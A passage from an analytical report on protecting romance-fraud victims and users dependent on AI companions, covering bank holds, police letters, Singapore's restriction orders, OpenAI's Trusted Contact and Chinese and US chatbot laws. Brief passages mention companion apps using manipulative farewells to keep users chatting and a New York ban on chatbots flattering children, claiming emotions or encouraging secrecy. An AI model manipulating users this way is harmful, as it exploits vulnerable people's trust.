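US brokerage firms can hold some payments for much longer than British banks can. Their regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), allows a hold if the firm reasonably believes that someone is exploiting a customer who is 65 or older, or an adult whose impairment prevents them from protecting their own interests. The hold can last 15 to 25 business days at first. The firm can add 30 more if it has reported the case to a state authority or a court, for a maximum of 55 business days, or 11 weeks, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026). A state agency can ask for longer.

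An eleven-week hold may still be too short. Firms told FINRA that investigators had often not finished by then, and sometimes hadn't answered requests for an update. In January 2026 FINRA suggested allowing holds of up to 145 business days. The American Securities Association, which represents brokerage firms, objected that long holds could lock older people out of their own accounts, as reported in InvestmentNews' *American Securities Association urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal* (2026).

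The current rule would not have covered Jean Booth, who was 43 and had no known impairment. For customers like her, FINRA has proposed a "speed bump" that would let a firm place a hold of up to 10 business days whenever it reasonably believes there is fraud, whatever the customer's age. FINRA says it filed the proposal with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, in August 2026.

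Under the US system, firms must also make a reasonable effort to get the name of a trusted contact when a customer opens an account. This person can't make decisions about the account or move money, but the firm may contact them if it suspects exploitation. The customer usually chooses the contact before any fraudster is involved, so the firm doesn't have to guess during a crisis which relative is safe to talk to. A British bank with no such name on file may hesitate to deal with the family, and one firm in the FCA review took no action on a report from a customer's father.

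Many accounts have no trusted contact. In a 2024 survey, 42% of US investors said they had named one, up from 38% in 2021. Another 53% said they hadn't, but about half of them were willing to. FINRA proposes to let firms use the more familiar term "emergency contact" and apply a customer's choice of contact to all of their accounts. In response, state securities regulators said they want firms to explain in writing when they might call the contact, because some firms don't (NASAA, 2026).

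SIFMA (2026), a securities industry trade association, argued that a firm should be free to decide whether to contact anyone when it suspects fraud but has no sign that the customer is vulnerable. That seems reasonable for a stolen password, which the customer will want to fix. It is less convincing for romance fraud, because a capable adult may be just as attached to the fraudster as a vulnerable one. But a customer who named a sister as a contact in case of illness may not have expected the firm to tell her about a love affair. Explaining this possibility when the customer names a contact would make a later call easier to defend.

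These adoption figures don't show how often a call to a trusted contact stops a fraud. The contact may believe the fraudster's story, as Ann's friend did after the flowers arrived, or may already have fallen out with the victim over the relationship. Still, a trusted contact can be called even when there is no payment or crime, so the idea could also be useful for people with AI companions.

### Before the money moves

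Dating and social media platforms could step in much earlier than banks. The FCA found that 85% of the frauds it reviewed had started online, particularly on these platforms. A bank typically learns about the relationship only when the victim starts paying.

Vermont law requires a dating service to notify members in the state if they replied to someone it later banned over suspected fraud. The notice must identify the banned profile, explain that the person may have used a false identity or might try to obtain money, and advise members never to send money to another member.

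Unlike a general warning, such a notice is about a particular person, so the reader doesn't have to work out whether it applies to them. It can also arrive before the first request for money if the service bans the account quickly enough.

By the time a platform notifies users that it has banned someone they were talking to, the fraudster may have moved the conversation to another app. There, the fraudster can blame the ban on a false report by a jealous former partner, or even predict the notice before it arrives. If the ban is a mistake, the notice damages an honest person's reputation with everyone they were talking to. The wording "may have used a false identity" is fairer to the banned person, but it also lets a victim keep hoping that the person is genuine.

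Messaging services can put a warning inside the conversation. Google's Messages app, for example, can analyse messages on the user's phone and warn of a likely scam, without sending private conversations to Google. But the software still has to recognise the fraud, and the filters that Gressel and colleagues tested failed to do so.

A dating service could show a warning when someone asks to continue on another app. That request is easy to detect and often comes early, but honest couples make it too, so most of these warnings would probably be false alarms. A mild reminder with a button for reporting the profile might be acceptable at that point, but blocking the conversation would not be.

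Neither the telephone experiments on warnings nor the simulated banking app tested a notice about a banned account, so we can't infer from their results how well one would work. We couldn't learn this from the number of notices sent either. A platform could randomly vary the wording and timing and see who stops replying, but it couldn't see whether people who had moved to another app were still replying there. It would need banks to report whether the same people later sent money.

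Banks and platforms have begun to share some information. UK Finance reports that a trial of shared intelligence with one major platform improved the detection of fraudulent adverts by 30%. But adverts are much easier to judge than private relationships. Unlike banks, British platforms have no duty to refund victims, and UK Finance wants them to contribute to the cost of fraud. UK Finance represents the banks that currently pay, but its point about incentives is fair, since a platform that had to share the cost of a romance fraud would have more reason to find out whether its notices work.

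## What happens when police or governments step in?

A bank sees its own customers' payments but usually has to ask what they are for. Some police forces can search financial records from many firms at once, so they can look for victims who haven't complained to anyone. They can then write to those people or call them. In Singapore, police can also order banks to stop victims from moving their own money.

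### Project Sunbird

Western Australia started Project Sunbird in 2012 to reach people who were sending money to fraudsters in West Africa. *How to tackle cyber crime before people even know they're a victim* (Cross, 2015) divides the project into five stages: identification, intervention, interruption, intelligence and investigation.

The state police looked for likely victims by searching financial records for money sent to Benin, Ghana, Nigeria, Sierra Leone and Togo. Analysts removed business payments and transfers by African residents to relatives back home, according to *Operation/Project Sunbird*, a page from the state's scam information service, WA ScamNet. Most of the remaining senders were in fake relationships with someone they had met online and never seen in person.

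The state's Department of Commerce then wrote to these senders. The first letter warned that they might be victims of fraud, encouraged them to stop paying and invited them to get in touch. The department addressed it to "the Householder", so anyone in the home might open it. That could alert a relative who had noticed nothing, but someone the sender had reason to fear could also learn of a private payment.

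If the payments continued, the department sent a second letter, addressed to the sender by name, with more detail and a fact sheet for fraud victims. Staff also tried to interrupt the fraud, for example by getting the fraudsters' email and social media accounts shut down. Some victims had one-to-one "proof it's a scam" sessions with officials and detectives. Both agencies collected information from the people who responded, and the police used it to investigate local offenders or refer cases abroad.

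Between March 2013 and July 2014, the department sent first letters to 1,969 people. The agencies compared each person's transfers in the three months before and after the letter. About 66% stopped sending money to the five countries, and another 14% sent less. Of those who kept sending money and received a second letter, 44% stopped and 33% sent less.

We can estimate the share of people who would stop after one or two letters by assuming that everyone who continued after the first letter received a second and responded as its actual recipients did. After the first letter, 66% stopped sending money and 34% continued. If 44% of those who continued then stopped, that would add 15 percentage points, for a total of about 81%, or roughly 1,590 people.

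This calculation also assumes that nobody started again, but some people did. WA ScamNet's *2015 Scams Review* gives results for the following year's letters after three months and after longer monitoring. Between the two, the share of people who had stopped fell from 78% to 72% after a first letter and from 62% to 50% after a second. So about one in 13 of those who stopped after a first letter resumed, compared with about one in five after a second. The second group had already ignored one warning, which may be why more of them resumed.

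The true relapse rate could be higher, because some people may have started again after the longer monitoring ended. Counting the known relapses, the combined rate for that year would still be about 86%.

### How many would have stopped anyway?

The agencies had no control group of similar senders who received no letter, so we don't know how many people would have stopped without one. Romance frauds also end when victims run out of money, fraudsters lose interest or relatives step in. The police picked people because they were sending money at the time, and some of them may have planned only one or two payments. If half would have stopped within three months anyway, the first letter would have caused only 16 of the 66 percentage points.

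The letters may have seemed more effective than they were. Cross points out that the agencies could not tell whether people had stopped sending money or had started sending it to other countries. If a fraudster heard about the letter and asked for the next payment through an account in Europe, the project would have counted that victim as a success.

Reported losses to relationship fraud in Western Australia fell by 55%, from A$10.9 million in 2014 to A$4.9 million in 2015, and WA ScamNet partly credits Project Sunbird. But while the number of people reporting relationship fraud fell by 40%, the number reporting buying and selling scams, which the project's letters did not target, fell by 51%, so people may just have reported fewer scams that year. With only 98 relationship fraud victims in 2015, a few very large losses could also change the total a lot.

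There is more direct evidence that the letters helped some people. By May 2014, more than 150 recipients had contacted WA ScamNet. Together they had lost nearly A$9.5 million, or about A$63,000 each. Some recipients were already suspicious, and Cross thinks the letter may have helped them recognise the fraud. Two people told police they had been on the verge of suicide before the letter arrived. But fewer than one recipient in 12 got in touch, and we know much less about the others.

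### Letters compared with no letter

A trial in the United States did include a control group. For *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention* (2023), Langton, Preble and colleagues worked with the US Postal Inspection Service, which investigates mail crime. The victims had posted money in response to mail scams, which typically involve a fake prize, lottery or psychic reading. Postal inspectors intercepted the envelopes and identified the victims from the return addresses.

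The inspectors returned the unopened envelopes to the victims. The researchers randomly assigned the households to receive nothing more, a warning letter, or the letter followed by other mailings. These mailings, which included a brochure, a newspaper and a thank-you card, encouraged people to see themselves as "fraud fighters" rather than victims. For four months, the inspectors checked whether the households posted money to suspected fraudsters again.

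| What the household received | Households | Paid again within four months | Difference from no letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned payment only | 766 | 28.6% | – |
| One letter | 763 | 26.2% | 2.4 percentage points lower |
| Letter and further mailings | 724 | 23.5% | 5.1 percentage points lower |

During those four months, 74% of the households that received a single letter paid nothing, but so did more than 71% of those that received no letter. The difference, about two households in 100, is small enough to be due to chance. Without a control group, the inspectors could have reported that a single letter stopped 74% of victims.

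The full series prevented about one household in 20 from paying again, a statistically significant result (p = 0.029) reported in *Calling all fraud fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026). In relative terms, the single letter cut repeat payments by 8% and the full series by 18%. An earlier summary, *A fraud awareness mail campaign significantly reduces rates of revictimization* (DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues, 2024), gives 22.4% for the full series, but the household counts in the main report support 18%.

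The series may owe some of its success to timing, because households were still receiving mailings during part of the four months. But most of the letters came late. The inspectors intercepted the payments between July 2021 and January 2023, and the first letters went out in March 2023. Prompt warnings might have worked better.

The trial shows why Project Sunbird needed a control group, but we can't use it to judge how well Sunbird's letters worked, because it dealt with mail fraud rather than romance fraud. Langton and colleagues also analysed the customer databases of four mail fraud operations, in which the average payment was $24 for a prize scam and $34 for a psychic scam. Romance fraud victims should be harder to persuade, because they have to give up a partner they may talk to every day rather than the hope of a prize. But Sunbird's letters were about payments the person was making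 at the time, which could make them more persuasive than a warning about future scams.

The databases also give reason to distrust short follow-ups. About 38% of victims paid only once. Those who paid again did so an average of 201 days after their first payment, so a three-month check would have wrongly counted many of these repeat victims as having stopped. Romance fraud victims probably pay more often than that, but a three-month gap could still be just a pause between two of the fraudster's invented crises.

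The letters had small effects, but they seem to have upset few people. Of about 130 recipients who answered the relevant survey questions, roughly 85% wanted another alert if they responded to a scam again. About 70% had never talked to anyone about what had happened, so for many of them the letter may have been the first time anyone raised it.

### Does the wording matter?

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) began sending letters modelled on Sunbird's in August 2014. About 60% of the 1,500 recipients stopped sending money overseas for at least six weeks, according to Computerworld's *ACCC intervenes to stop scam victims sending money overseas*. Six weeks is a short follow-up. The ACCC's deputy chair, Delia Rickard, also acknowledged that some recipients might not be victims.

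The ACCC also tested letters that described the risk in terms of either what people could lose or what they could gain. *Scam warning letters and risky financial transfers*, by the behavioural science consultancy The Decision Lab, reports that risky transfers fell by 75%, but that the test did not establish which wording worked best. It does not mention a group that received no letter, so we should treat the 75% as cautiously as Sunbird's 66%.

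Akesson and colleagues found a similar result in their simulated banking app, where buttons that made it easy to cancel or call the bank had a much larger effect than changes to the wording. An agency might therefore gain more by following up on its letters than by perfecting them. Tone could still matter for people who feel ashamed. Langton and DeLiema (2025), in *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign to reduce repeat mail*, advise social workers to be firm and direct without blaming the victim, and to explain how persuasive the fraudsters' methods are.

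A warning may work best when it arrives through the same channel as the fraud, which for romance fraud is usually the victim's phone. The National Anti-Scam Centre, part of the ACCC, has tried this with police. After Philippine authorities investigated a scam compound in Manila in November 2024, Australian investigators searched the evidence from its computers and phones and found more than 5,000 Australian phone numbers. The centre texted the owners to warn them that romance fraudsters might have targeted them.

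Because this method starts with the fraudsters' messages, it can find people who haven't paid anything yet. But it depends on a successful raid, and the work took specialists hundreds of hours, during which other fraudsters could have contacted the same people. An unexpected text about money also looks a lot like a scam. The centre announced the texts on the day it sent them, so the announcement contains no results.

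Officials could test such warnings fairly without denying any victim help. If they have more names than they can contact in a week, they could choose at random whom to contact first, then compare those people's payments with the payments of people still waiting. They could also choose at random who gets a letter and who gets a phone call. In either test, they should track people's payments to any country for at least a year.

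### Operation Level Up

The FBI contacts victims more directly. In January 2024, with support from the Secret Service, it launched Operation Level Up to find people currently caught in cryptocurrency investment fraud. Some of these frauds are romance baiting, but others begin with an advertisement or an investment group. Agents send an email, then follow up by phone, according to WMAR-2 News' *The FBI is calling*. One agent in Baltimore has called people at work.

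In 2025 the FBI notified 3,780 victims, 78% of whom did not know they were being defrauded, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report as Americans lose billions* (2026). Orrick's *DOJ releases report on elder fraud and abuse* (2025) gives nearly the same share, 77%, for the 6,475 people the FBI had notified by the end of June 2025.

The FBI estimates that notifying victims in 2025 saved them more than $225 million, or about $60,000 each. It puts the total saved since the operation began at more than $500 million. An FBI agent told WMAR-2 News that an earlier estimate covered money people had planned to send to the fraudsters. For example, one victim was about to withdraw $750,000 from a retirement account, and another was selling her house to invest $500,000.

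Planned payments give only a rough estimate of savings. Some victims would have discovered the fraud before they paid, or failed to raise the money. Others may have paid after the FBI contacted them. The estimate could also be too low, because a victim who sent the planned $50,000 might have later sent more. To check it, the FBI could ask the same people a year later how much they had sent since the call.

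Victims may not believe a warning, even when it comes from the FBI. A woman WMAR-2 News calls Karen met a fraudster on a Korean messaging app, chatted for several weeks and started by investing $2,000. The FBI emailed her that it thought she was being scammed, but she assumed the email itself was a scam. She eventually lost about $3 million. Her caution was reasonable, since fraudsters do pose as police officers, as some of the victims Whitty interviewed had discovered. The FBI advises people to check by calling their local field office, but this helps only if they take the message seriously enough to call.

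Telling victims about the fraud can also be dangerous. In 2025 the FBI referred 38 people, about one in 100 of those it notified, to a victim specialist for suicide intervention. The specialist stayed in contact with them until local police arrived. Project Sunbird's letter, by contrast, helped the two people who were already close to suicide. An agent on the phone may be able to hear how someone is taking the news, but an agency that sends a letter has no way to know.

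### Who can information reach?

Most of the people the FBI contacts don't know about the fraud, so a warning gives them new information. This makes them easier to help than someone like Jean Booth, who suspected the truth before her first payment. But the 78% figure measures only what people knew before the FBI contacted them, not how many believed the warning. Karen didn't know either, and the email didn't stop her. Some victims may also have had doubts but been too embarrassed to admit them to an agent.

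The other 22%, or about 830 people in 2025, already knew about the fraud, so telling them again would probably do little. They may need help with whatever keeps them involved, such as debt, loneliness or the hope of getting their money back.

The high share of unaware victims may also reflect the type of fraud. A fake trading platform shows its victims false profits, and someone who invested for profit has little reason to continue once they accept that the profits don't exist. But a romance fraud victim may still want the relationship after learning the truth. We therefore can't assume that 78% of romance fraud victims are unaware, or that learning the truth would be enough to make them stop.

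Most users of AI companions already know they are talking to an AI, so a warning would have to include something else, such as how much sleep they are losing because of the relationship.

### Singapore's restriction orders

Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, which took effect on 1 July 2025, lets police stop payments by someone who refuses to believe their warnings about a scam. While Parliament was considering the law, the government cited the case of a 64-year-old woman who had given S$400,000 to a supposed lover, according to The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams*.

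Under the Act, a police officer can issue a restriction order if the officer has reason to believe that a person will send or hand over money to a scammer, or borrow money for one. The order must also be necessary to protect the person, taking into account how long relatives, police or charities need to reduce the risk by other means, according to the text in LawPlayer's *Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2025). Police also consider whether the person has already paid the scammer and is still in contact, according to The Star's *Police can freeze bank accounts for scam protection* (2025).

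The government describes the order as a last resort, for use only after other attempts to convince the person have failed. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025) explains how it works in practice:

| Feature | Rule |
|---|---|
| What it blocks | Transfers out of the person's accounts, cash machines, credit cards and loans |
| Which banks | Singapore's seven major retail banks by default, and others if there is reason to suspect that the person will use them |
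| Length | Up to 30 days, with up to five extensions of 30 days each |
| Living money | The person applies to the police, who decide each request |
| Early end | Police can cancel the order if the person is no longer at risk |
| Appeal | To the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final; the order stays in force in the meantime |

An order can therefore last about six months. Sending it to all seven major banks at once makes it harder for the person to get around it by switching banks. British banks, by contrast, can hold a suspicious payment for only a few days, and the customer can try again elsewhere.

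These are strong powers for the police to hold without a court's approval. The Commissioner can decide an appeal from documents alone, without a hearing. The Act does not require evidence that the person lacks mental capacity, so an order can override a capable adult's choice, and that needs its own justification. An order also covers joint accounts, so a husband or wife who has done nothing risky may have to ask the police for access to shared money.

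### The woman who thought she was helping Elon Musk

The first order concerned a 75-year-old woman who believed she was helping Elon Musk manage his business. Mothership's *S'pore woman, 75, thought she was speaking to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the scammer contacted her on social media, moved the conversation to WhatsApp and used AI to make video calls. Over three or four years she sent him about S$600,000, usually S$1,000 to S$5,000 at a time. She and the scammer talked late at night, and her family suspected nothing at first.

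In April 2025 she tried to transfer S$67,000. Standard Chartered Bank noticed, and the police contacted her family. She wouldn't show them the messages and rejected explanations from her family and the police. She kept trying to send money from her own and relatives' accounts, and planned to sell her S$2 million apartment and cancel her insurance policies. One of her daughters stayed on constant alert, even after hand surgery.

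The police issued the order on 10 July, nine days after the Act took effect. Her daughters called it "the best thing that happened to [their] family". They said that without it, their 83-year-old father might not have been able to have heart valve surgery the following January.

The order protected the family's money but did not change her mind. Even with all five extensions, it could have lasted only until early January 2026. When her daughters spoke to journalists in March, she still did not believe she had been scammed. Doctors had diagnosed her with psychosis in late 2025, which may help explain why evidence made so little difference. For someone in her position, an order may help most by allowing time to get medical help.

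Her case is unusual, and nothing in Mothership's account suggests that she was in love with the supposed Musk. But it resembles romance fraud in many ways, including the long private conversations, the small payments and her anger at relatives who tried to help.

### A power that police rarely use

By 15 February 2026 the police had issued 12 orders, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). Nine were still in force. The police had lifted one because the person no longer seemed likely to pay the scammer, and two had reached the limit of five extensions. The total had risen to 14 by 24 March, according to Mothership.

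Three completed orders are too few to give a success rate. Two of them ended because they expired, not because the police had decided the person was safe. It would help to know whether those two people then sent more money. If they did, the orders only delayed the loss, though a delay still gives a family time to separate its savings or find a doctor.

Ten of the 12 people had asked for money for daily expenses, and the police approved their requests. The ministry says it handles such requests quickly. But a member of parliament had asked whether banks could instead set spending limits or let regular bill payments continue, so that people wouldn't need permission for each withdrawal. The banks said this would require major changes to their systems, and the government decided not to make it a priority. The order therefore still places the same restrictions on someone who would be safe with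 a weekly allowance as on someone trying to send away the price of a home.

The orders are very rare compared with the number of frauds. Singapore recorded 373 internet love scams in the first half of 2026, with an average loss of S$22,709, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). In about 81% of reported scams of all kinds, victims transferred the money themselves. The orders are meant as a last resort, and police may need few of them because they can persuade most victims. Police estimate that they and their partners prevented at least S$127.1 million in losses in those six months by intervening with victims. But they can't restrict the account of someone they don't know about, and many victims report a fraud only after it is over.

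The orders would be of little use against most harmful relationships with AI. Under the Act, police can issue one only if an officer has reason to believe that someone has taken part in a scam offence and has interacted with the victim remotely. The man behind the fake Musk meets that test even though he used AI for his video calls. A company that sells a lawful companion app does not, so police could not issue an order to someone who was spending their savings on the app. The family would have to find help elsewhere, perhaps from the company.

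## Who can now be alerted about a user's relationship with an AI?

The company that runs an AI can see signs of trouble in conversations that relatives don't read. To alert a relative, it must know whom to contact and have either the user's permission or a legal duty. Since May 2026, adults who use ChatGPT have been able to name someone for the company to alert, and since July, companion services in China have had to ask users for an emergency contact. But nearly all of these alerts are for emergencies, such as a risk of suicide, so a family is unlikely to hear from the company just because someone has become dependent on an AI.

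### ChatGPT's Trusted Contact

US brokerage firms ask customers for a trusted contact in case someone exploits them financially. OpenAI's version, which it began to introduce on 7 May 2026, is for adults who may be at risk of harming themselves. It is optional, and OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The user names one adult in ChatGPT's settings, such as a friend, relative or carer.
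2. That person receives an invitation and has a week to accept it. If they decline or don't answer, the user can ask someone else.
3. Software monitors the user's conversations for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern.
4. If the software finds any, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first, and suggests ways to start that conversation.
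5. A small team of trained reviewers decides whether the concern is serious. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers think it is serious, the contact receives a short notice by email, text message or in the app. The notice gives the general reason but nothing from the chat.

OpenAI's current help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, describes the trigger as talk of suicide, whereas the announcement referred to self-harm. The narrower wording might leave out people who injure themselves without wanting to die. We can't tell from the wording alone whether the reviewers have changed what they look for.

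OpenAI also promises on the help page that it won't send the conversation to a reviewer or notify the contact unless ChatGPT has already told the user that a notice is possible. This gives the user a little time to act before the contact finds out. Some users will call the contact themselves, which may be the best outcome. Others may feel exposed and close the app, or continue with another chatbot whose provider has nobody to contact.

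An hour can be too long if someone is in immediate danger. OpenAI doesn't present the feature as an emergency service, and ChatGPT still encourages users to contact crisis lines or emergency services when appropriate.

From OpenAI's sample notice, the contact learns little more than that the user "discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern". The contact can't tell whether the user described a plan for that evening or a feeling from years ago, or whether the user regards ChatGPT as a tool or a partner.

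OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* therefore advises contacts to ask open questions, listen before offering solutions, and ask plainly about suicide, which research shows does not make suicidal thoughts more likely. It advises against using guilt, such as by telling the person how much their death would hurt others. A contact who can't reach the user can try someone else who knows them, or call the emergency services if the danger seems immediate.

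The short notice lets people who hide their AI relationships name a contact, such as a sister, without her learning about the relationship from OpenAI. They might refuse to name anyone if the notice included their chats. But if the sister asks how they are and they answer "Fine", she has little else to go on.

### Who the feature misses

Trusted Contact works only for people who have someone to name. Someone who turned to an AI because people had abandoned them may be at high risk and have no friend or relative they would trust with such a notice. Each account can have only one contact, so nobody else is notified if that person is asleep or on a flight. The feature also covers only personal accounts, so it excludes people who confide in ChatGPT through a work or university account.

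Users can remove their contact at any time. This probably makes more people willing to sign up, but it also lets someone who has decided to hide a crisis remove the contact first.

The announcement gives no figures for how many people have named a contact, how often reviewers send a notice or how often a notice is mistaken. OpenAI acknowledges that a notice may not reflect exactly what the user is experiencing. The number of users who name a contact could be low, since many US investors haven't named a trusted contact even though their brokerage firms must ask for one.

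To judge the feature, we would need to know at least how many conversations the software flags, what share of these the reviewers pass on and what the contacts find when they get in touch. Those figures would still leave out crises that the software missed. A comparison between users who have named a contact and those who haven't would also be misleading, because people with a close friend to name are probably safer to begin with. OpenAI could invite randomly chosen users to name a contact, then some months later ask both them and the users it didn't invite whether they had got help in a crisis. The study would need very many users, because few would have a crisis in that time.

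### Alerts to parents

OpenAI already had a similar system for teenagers. A parent or guardian whose account is linked to a teenager's can receive an alert if the teenager shows signs of acute distress. Software and trained reviewers can trigger these alerts, which in rare cases may also lead to police being notified, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*.

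An adult can choose to have a friend alerted instead of a parent, but a teenager's alert goes to the parent or guardian. That is usually reasonable, since parents are responsible for their children and can take them to a doctor. However, alerting a parent could make things worse for a teenager who is distressed about violence at home. Reviewers who had read the conversation might spot this risk, but software that only checks for distress might not.

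OpenAI also can't alert a parent unless the family has linked their accounts, though it may still give a user it thinks is under 18 a more restricted version of ChatGPT. The teenagers who most need an alert may be the ones whose parents don't know they use ChatGPT.

### China's rules

Chinese law requires companion services to be able to contact someone. The Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services took effect on 15 July 2026 and apply to services that imitate a person's character and ways of thinking and talking, and that offer continuing emotional interaction. Customer service bots, study tools and work assistants are exempt unless they offer such interaction.

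A Japanese law firm has translated the full text in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Under Article 12, providers must require users to register and to supply necessary information, such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. What the provider must do next depends on how serious the problem is:

| What the provider notices | What it must do | Does it contact anyone else? |
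|---|---|---|
| Two hours of continuous use | Remind the user to watch the time, and again after every further two hours | No |
| Signs of excessive dependence or addiction | Show a prominent reminder, such as a pop-up, that the replies come from an AI | No |
| Extreme emotions | Generate calming replies and encourage the user to seek help | No |
| A major loss of property, or a clear threat to life or health, such as suicide | Step in with help and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact | Yes |

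Lawyers disagree about how much choice providers have about contacting someone in an emergency. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, write that providers must do so "when necessary". That condition is absent from City-Yuwa's translation and from the English summary in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). If the stricter reading is right, a provider must make contact even if it thinks calling the family would do harm.

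The duty to act on a major loss of property goes well beyond Trusted Contact. It applies whether the user is about to lose the property or has already lost it, even if the AI did not cause the loss. Someone who tells an AI companion about sending their savings to a person they have never met could therefore trigger a call to a relative, which might catch a romance fraud that the bank had missed.

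But the rules don't define a major loss, so a bad week on the stock market might also count. The emergency contact could also be the person taking the money. A woman might name her nephew as a contact and later tell her AI companion that her savings are disappearing. If the nephew is stealing them, the alert would warn him that she has noticed.

Chinese users must supply the information to register, whereas ChatGPT users can choose not to use Trusted Contact. The Chinese rules also don't require the contact to agree in advance, so some people may first learn that a friend named them when the provider calls about a crisis.

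The rules don't set out what the provider may tell the contact. Article 16 bars providers from giving a user's conversations to anyone else unless another law allows it or the user has clearly consented. A cautious provider would probably send a short notice much like OpenAI's.

Users must also be able to leave easily. When someone asks to stop, by pressing a button, speaking or typing a keyword, the provider must end the service promptly and not prolong the conversation. This rules out the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found on popular companion apps.

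The fines are tiny for a large company. According to Latham & Watkins, they reach 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, when a violation harms someone's life or health. Doubao, one of China's biggest AI apps, had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026. Regulators can also order a provider to stop the service, which is a much stronger threat. Some of the largest companies shut down their user-made characters around the time the rules took effect.

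### Chinese children and their guardians

The rules ban virtual partners and relatives for anyone under 18, and children under 14 need a parent's or guardian's consent to use other services of this kind. Providers must offer a mode for minors that lets guardians receive safety alerts, see an overview of the child's use, block particular characters and limit spending.

These protections work only if the provider knows the user is a child. ByteDance, the company behind Doubao, sent users of the characters it had closed to its companion app Maoxiang. Just Security found that Maoxiang's privacy policy, updated on the day the rules took effect, still treated age checks as something the company "may" require, and that the mode for minors was off by default. Children can also register with an adult's phone number or identity number. A child who did so could name a classmate as the emergency contact,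 and the parents might not be told even in a crisis.

### The human takeover that China dropped

The draft rules that China released at the end of 2025 would have gone further. They would have required a human employee to take over the conversation from the AI if a user clearly raised self-harm. Singer and Sheehan (2026) describe this requirement as "striking and logistically complicated" in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*. A provider with millions of users would need trained staff on duty day and night.

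They also report the scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that suddenly bringing in another person could make the crisis worse, because the user thought the conversation was private. This is plausible, especially for people who chose a chatbot because no human would hear them. It is less persuasive if the service first tells the user and asks whether they would like to talk to a person. ChatGPT's reviewers intrude less, because they may read the conversation but don't join it, and the user knows this beforehand.

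The final text replaces human takeover with emergency contacts for everyone, whereas the draft required contacts only for minors and older people. The text gives no reason for the change, so we don't know whether regulators accepted Daum's argument, worried about the cost or had some other motive.

The change solves the problem of a stranger appearing in the chat, but a call to a relative can also feel like a betrayal. Someone who chose a chatbot to avoid burdening their family might find it easier to talk to a trained stranger than to a relative. The final rules still require providers to offer help in an emergency, so a company could connect willing users to trained staff, but it would also have to contact the relative.

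### What US states require

Twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots by 1 September 2026 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require providers to tell users they are talking to an AI, to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to refer the user to a crisis service.

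That referral goes to the user. None of the duties that Tobey and colleagues describe as common to these laws involves telling a friend or relative. In Colorado, Georgia and Oregon, providers must also have a procedure for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. In Oregon, for example, the AI must offer the user "additional intervention" if they keep expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving details of crisis services.

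New York's law, which has applied since 5 November 2025, requires companion services to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). William Fry's *China’s Draft Framework for Emotionally Interactive AI* adds that during long use, the service must tell the user again every three hours that it isn't human.

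California's *SB 243*, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a companion chatbot from talking to users unless its operator has a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or text line, and the operator must publish it online. Operators must also report to a state office every year. Those reports may help the state supervise companies, but they don't alert anyone who could check on a particular user.

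OpenAI therefore does more for adults who name a contact than these state laws generally require. Because OpenAI offers the feature voluntarily, it could withdraw it.

### California's new law for children

California will soon involve some parents under SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026. It replaces the parts of SB 243 that protect minors, and most of its new duties start on 1 July 2027. Operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. The law covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which probably includes some general-purpose chatbots.

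Descriptions of the law differ on whether the operator has to alert a parent. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, an analysis from the law firm ZwillGen, write that if there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, the operator must choose between alerting a linked parent and offering the child direct access to a crisis service such as 988, the US crisis line. In a press release, the California State Senate describes notifying a parent as mandatory, both in that situation and when the operator knows that the child has harmed themselves.

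If Eichen and Leong are right, an operator could obey the law by always showing the child a button for the 988 crisis line and never telling the family anything. That would protect teenagers who are afraid of their parents, but it would also mean that parents who could have helped are not alerted.

An earlier version of the bill had a lower threshold. It would have required the operator to tell a linked parent within 12 hours if the child's account showed a substantial risk of a "covered harm", according to a legislative analysis of California's *SB 1119*. By either account of the signed version, a parent is alerted only about suicide or self-harm.

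A second New York law, signed on 28 October 2026 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, prohibits a dozen "unsafe" features when a companion chatbot talks to someone under 18. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that these include flattery, claims to have emotions or a real relationship with the child, and messages that encourage secrecy. The ban on encouraging secrecy could help parents indirectly, because a child may be more willing to mention a chatbot that hasn't told them to keep it secret.

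More laws are likely to follow. State legislators introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills across 37 states in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

### Dependence without a crisis

Neither Trusted Contact nor any of the laws described here requires a provider to contact someone else because an adult has become dependent on an AI. China's rules come closest, since they treat dependence as a risk at any age and forbid providers to encourage it. But when a provider notices that an adult is dependent, it only has to remind the user. Just Security points out that the safety assessments Chinese providers must file cover how long people use the service but don't score dependence separately.

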